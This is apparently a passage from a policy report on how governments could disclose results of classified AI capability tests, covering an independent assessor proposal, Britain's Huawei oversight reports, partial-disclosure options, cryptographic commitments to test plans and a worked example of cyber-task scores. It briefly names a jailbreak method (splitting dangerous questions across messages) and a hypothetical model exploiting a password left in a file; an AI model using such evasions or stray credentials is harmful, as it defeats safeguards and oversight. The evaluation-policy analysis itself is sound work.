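### A separate assessor for the classified benchmark

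In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu on improving Executive Order 14409. Her plan, which also appears in the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), would have a federally funded research centre run the NSA's classified benchmark. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. The centre would keep full logs and report to the government whether the model "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined" on each standard. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

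The "undetermined" verdict is a good idea because it lets testers admit that their evidence is weak. But the report would be classified, so the public would not learn more about any model. Officials could add some openness by publishing a yearly count of each verdict.

The centres would also be more independent of developers than of the government, since they are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them better than letting the NSA check models against its own standard.

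She estimates that the scheme would cost $30–75 million in its first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations annually. After the first year, that is roughly $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation. Even the lowest first-year estimate is three times CAISI's annual budget.

Her other proposal is much cheaper, at $2.5 million initially and under $1 million a year for updates. After public comment, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. They might require an organisation to:

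- contribute significantly to a critical infrastructure sector and have a specific use for early access
- be able to protect that access
- produce a public security benefit that matches its commercial advantage
- oversee and log its use of the model

Officials could not select an organisation for being a developer's customer, which would address the concern that companies get early access through customer lists. Officials could still favour their friends under the third criterion, since nobody has a reliable way to compare a security benefit with a commercial one. But a rejected hospital or utility would know what it had to show. The memo cites an earlier failure, a federal cyber defence partnership that began in 2021 without clear membership criteria. The agency's own advisory committee later told it to clarify them.

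### How Britain reported on Huawei's defects

Britain has published the findings of confidential security tests without revealing where the flaws were. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which belonged to the Chinese company's UK subsidiary, examined equipment used in British telephone networks. An oversight board reported to the government on the centre's work every year. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) carries a notice that its contents are exempt from Britain's Freedom of Information Act, but the government published it.

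The board published specific figures. In one analysis, it found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. According to Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development*, the code had ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. The board also found that 22% of the functions for copying text were unsafe variants, although Huawei's secure coding standards were mandatory.

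A reader could conclude from this that Huawei did not track its own software or follow its own rules. An attacker would learn that old flaws were probably present, but would still have to find a vulnerable device and a way to reach it. The network operators received more information than the public because they had to manage the risk. According to CRN's *British Watchdog Finds ‘Serious’ Huawei Security Vulnerabilities*, they were told of several hundred vulnerabilities and issues in 2018.

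Publication also allowed readers to check Huawei's account of the 2019 report. In a statement by Huawei (2019), its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed the report confirmed that the company's equipment had no "backdoors". The board's finding was narrower. According to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the board did not attribute the problems to interference by the Chinese state, but it did find "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering.

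The next report covered 2019 and disclosed a flaw of "national significance" that had forced operators to take "extraordinary action", according to Commsrisk's *UK Spooks Found Huawei Network Flaw with ‘National Significance’*. It came out in September 2020, after operators had acted. HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) attributes the late publication to the pandemic and the board's work on US sanctions, not to security. Ernst & Young had audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The board could give only "limited assurance" that operators could manage the long-term risks.

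The method needs some care with AI, because describing a flaw can reveal how to exploit it. "Unsafe text-copying functions" describes a kind of flaw without revealing where it is. But if testers write that a model answers dangerous questions when a user splits them across several messages, they have described the attack itself. It would be safer to report that testers found six ways around the safeguards and that the developer had fixed five. The government may also have been more willing to embarrass Huawei, a foreign company that many officials distrusted, than it would be to embarrass a domestic AI developer.

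### Options for partial disclosure

A government can combine several kinds of disclosure, since each answers a different question.

| Option | What outsiders can establish | What it may leak | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public procedure with a classified annex | Which steps and deadlines should apply | Little, if security arrangements stay in the annex | Deciding what belongs in the annex |
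| Threshold in words | Which abilities lead to a review | What officials are worried about | Disputes over borderline models |
| Sample questions beside a held-out test | Whether the test is relevant and how hard it is | Hints about the remaining questions | Writing extra questions |
| Results with uncertainty | How strong the evidence is | Which model has a dangerous ability | More test runs |
| Pooled statistics | How many reviews take place and the overall trend | Individual results, if there are few models | Less accountability for each developer |
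| Delayed release | How the agency handled past reviews | Less and less as developers fix flaws | Information arrives too late for some decisions |
| Full access for cleared reviewers | That someone outside the agency checked the whole record | More people who could leak it | Clearances and scarce expertise |
| Cryptographic commitment | That the agency did not change its plan after a certain date | Nothing readable, if done correctly | Careful record-keeping |

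#### Procedures and thresholds

A classified annex is useful only if officials do not use it to hide inconvenient information. To discourage this, they could publish the annex's headings and a reason for withholding each part. California similarly requires developers to explain their redactions.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a "computing or capability screen" so developers know whether to expect a review. Export controls already work this way, with public limits on measures such as processor speed. A computing limit is easy to state and check, but it would miss a small model trained specifically for hacking, so it works best as a first filter.

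Thresholds stated in words can be reinterpreted after the test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones linked to risk. A tester could address this criticism by publishing a description of the threshold and giving the exact number only to an auditor before the test, so that developers don't have a number to aim for.

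#### Questions and results

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* offers advice to an international network of government evaluators. When real test questions are too dangerous to release, it suggests publishing synthetic examples and an account of how the testers made and checked the real ones. It also recommends keeping a large share of any test secret, because developers can use released questions to generate similar training material. The secret questions then serve as a control, since a model that does much better on published questions than on equally hard secret ones was probably trained on the published ones.

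Pooling results hides little when they are all the same. If an agency announced that it had reviewed four models and that all four had crossed the threshold, anyone who knew which models it had reviewed would know every result. Officials should check for this before they publish a total.

Delayed publication needs an end date, or it becomes another way to refuse to publish. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that the systems for approving drugs and vehicles produce records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. An AI agency could promise to publish results 90 days after a model's release, or when the developer has fixed the flaws if that takes longer, but within a year at the latest. Customers might already have chosen a model by then, but the public could still judge how the agency had behaved.

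#### Cleared reviewers

Cleared reviewers have different strengths. Technical auditors can tell whether a test was sound but usually cannot make an agency change it. Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies and report to Congress, can obtain an agency's records, but few have staff who know how to test AI models. Congressional committees have more power over an agency but have small staffs and their own political interests. The public has to trust all three, so each should publish at least an unclassified statement of what it checked and whether the agency followed its own rules.

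Technology may reduce the risk that reviewers leak information. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tested a way to run evaluations inside a protected area of a chip, so that neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. So far they have used it only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

#### A fingerprint of the test plan

A cryptographic commitment lets an agency prove that it did not move the threshold after seeing the score. Suppose the plan *m* contains the tasks, the scoring rules and the threshold. Before the test, the agency chooses a long random number *r*, joins it to the plan and publishes the fingerprint

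c = H(r ‖ m)

Here ‖ means "joined to", and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number, its fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the plan gives a very different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the plan from its fingerprint or to write another plan with the same fingerprint.

After the test, the agency gives *r* and *m* to an auditor, who recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the published one. Without the random number, a rival who knew the rest of the plan could guess the threshold by trying every value from 0% to 100% until the fingerprint matched.

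A match does not show that the plan was sensible or that the testers followed it, so the auditor also needs the logs. A dishonest agency could commit to several plans and later reveal the most convenient one. To rule this out, an agency should number its fingerprints and account for all of them. Making a separate fingerprint for each task would also let it reveal a few tasks later and keep the rest secret.

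### One result, three notices

Suppose an agency gives a model 40 secret cyber tasks and the model completes 24, or 60%. The agency has set its threshold at 50%. The shortest useful notice would be:

> We tested this model before its release. Its cyber capabilities meet our threshold for early review.

Readers learn that a test took place and what the verdict was, but not which version of the model the agency tested, or whether it barely reached the threshold or completed every task.

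A public summary could contain much more:

> We tested a near-final version of this model for 18 days with its safeguards off. The 40 tasks involved finding software flaws, writing attacks and moving through a network. The model completed 24 tasks, or 60% (95% interval: 45% to 74%). We set the threshold at 50% before the test and apply it to the observed rate, even if the interval extends below 50%. The developer has agreed to release the model to trusted partners first.

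The interval shows how well the model might do on similar tasks, treating these 40 as a random sample of them. Because it includes 50%, readers can see that the model's true success rate may be below the threshold. If that rate were exactly 50%, the model would complete 24 or more of the tasks about 13% of the time.

Readers can now challenge the agency's rule. They could argue that the whole interval should be above 50%, which would require the model to complete 27 tasks; 24 would count as "undetermined" in Liu's scheme. The agency could reply that missing a dangerous model is worse than reviewing a harmless one. Readers could also ask for a longer test, since the same 60% success rate on 100 tasks would give an interval of about 50.2% to 69%, with its lower end just above the threshold.

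The interval covers only the luck of which tasks the testers chose. It does not cover the possibility that they ran the test badly, which a cleared auditor could check with a third version:

> The model completed 12 of 15 flaw-finding tasks, 9 of 15 attack-writing tasks and 3 of 10 network tasks. Three of its 16 failures occurred when it ran out of its token budget. In two of its successes it used a password that we had left in a file by mistake. The tasks, settings and full records of every attempt are attached.

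The auditor can see that the verdict depends on details missing from the public summary. If a larger budget had turned those three failures into successes, the model would have completed 27 tasks and the interval would have been 52% to 80%, entirely above the threshold. Dropping the two tasks with the stray password would leave 22 successes out of 38, or 58%, so the password mistake matters less. The auditor could ask the agency to rerun the three unfinished tasks and publish the corrected total.

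There is a good case for keeping the breakdown by task secret while the model is new, because criminals would learn from it that the model is much better at finding flaws than at moving through a network. Trusted partners should have it so that they know what kind of attack to prepare for.

### Whether summaries still help attackers and rivals

Critics of disclosure can object that even the public summary is dangerous, because attackers can learn from it which model is worth stealing or tricking, and rivals can learn how far a competitor has got. Notices that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. If the agency never states its threshold but reports that a model that scored 60% crossed it and one that scored 45% did not, a developer can infer that the threshold lies between those scores, and each new notice may narrow the range.

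How much publishing test results helps attackers depends on what they already know. Developers advertise their models' abilities and publish many test results in system cards, so a government score often gives attackers little new information. It may help defenders more, as when British officials used UK AISI's findings to urge faster security updates. The case for publishing is much weaker for biology and for safeguards that a developer has not yet fixed, where pooled or delayed results are safer.

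Rivals gain most from learning about a model before its launch. If the agency waits until release to publish, rivals can usually test the model themselves, although they cannot switch off its safeguards. Developers can also check a draft for trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues would give a company a structured chance to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions. The agency could enforce this by setting a deadline for comments and publishing the kinds of changes the company requested.

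As with the bank regulator, an agency can also reveal something by staying silent, such as an alarming score. It can avoid this by using the same headings for every model and deciding in advance which headings to withhold. To keep developers from working out the threshold by comparing several notices, it can report scores in broad bands, such as 40% to 70%, and place the threshold well inside a band. Scores of 45% and 60% would then look the same, and a developer would learn only that the threshold was somewhere in that range.
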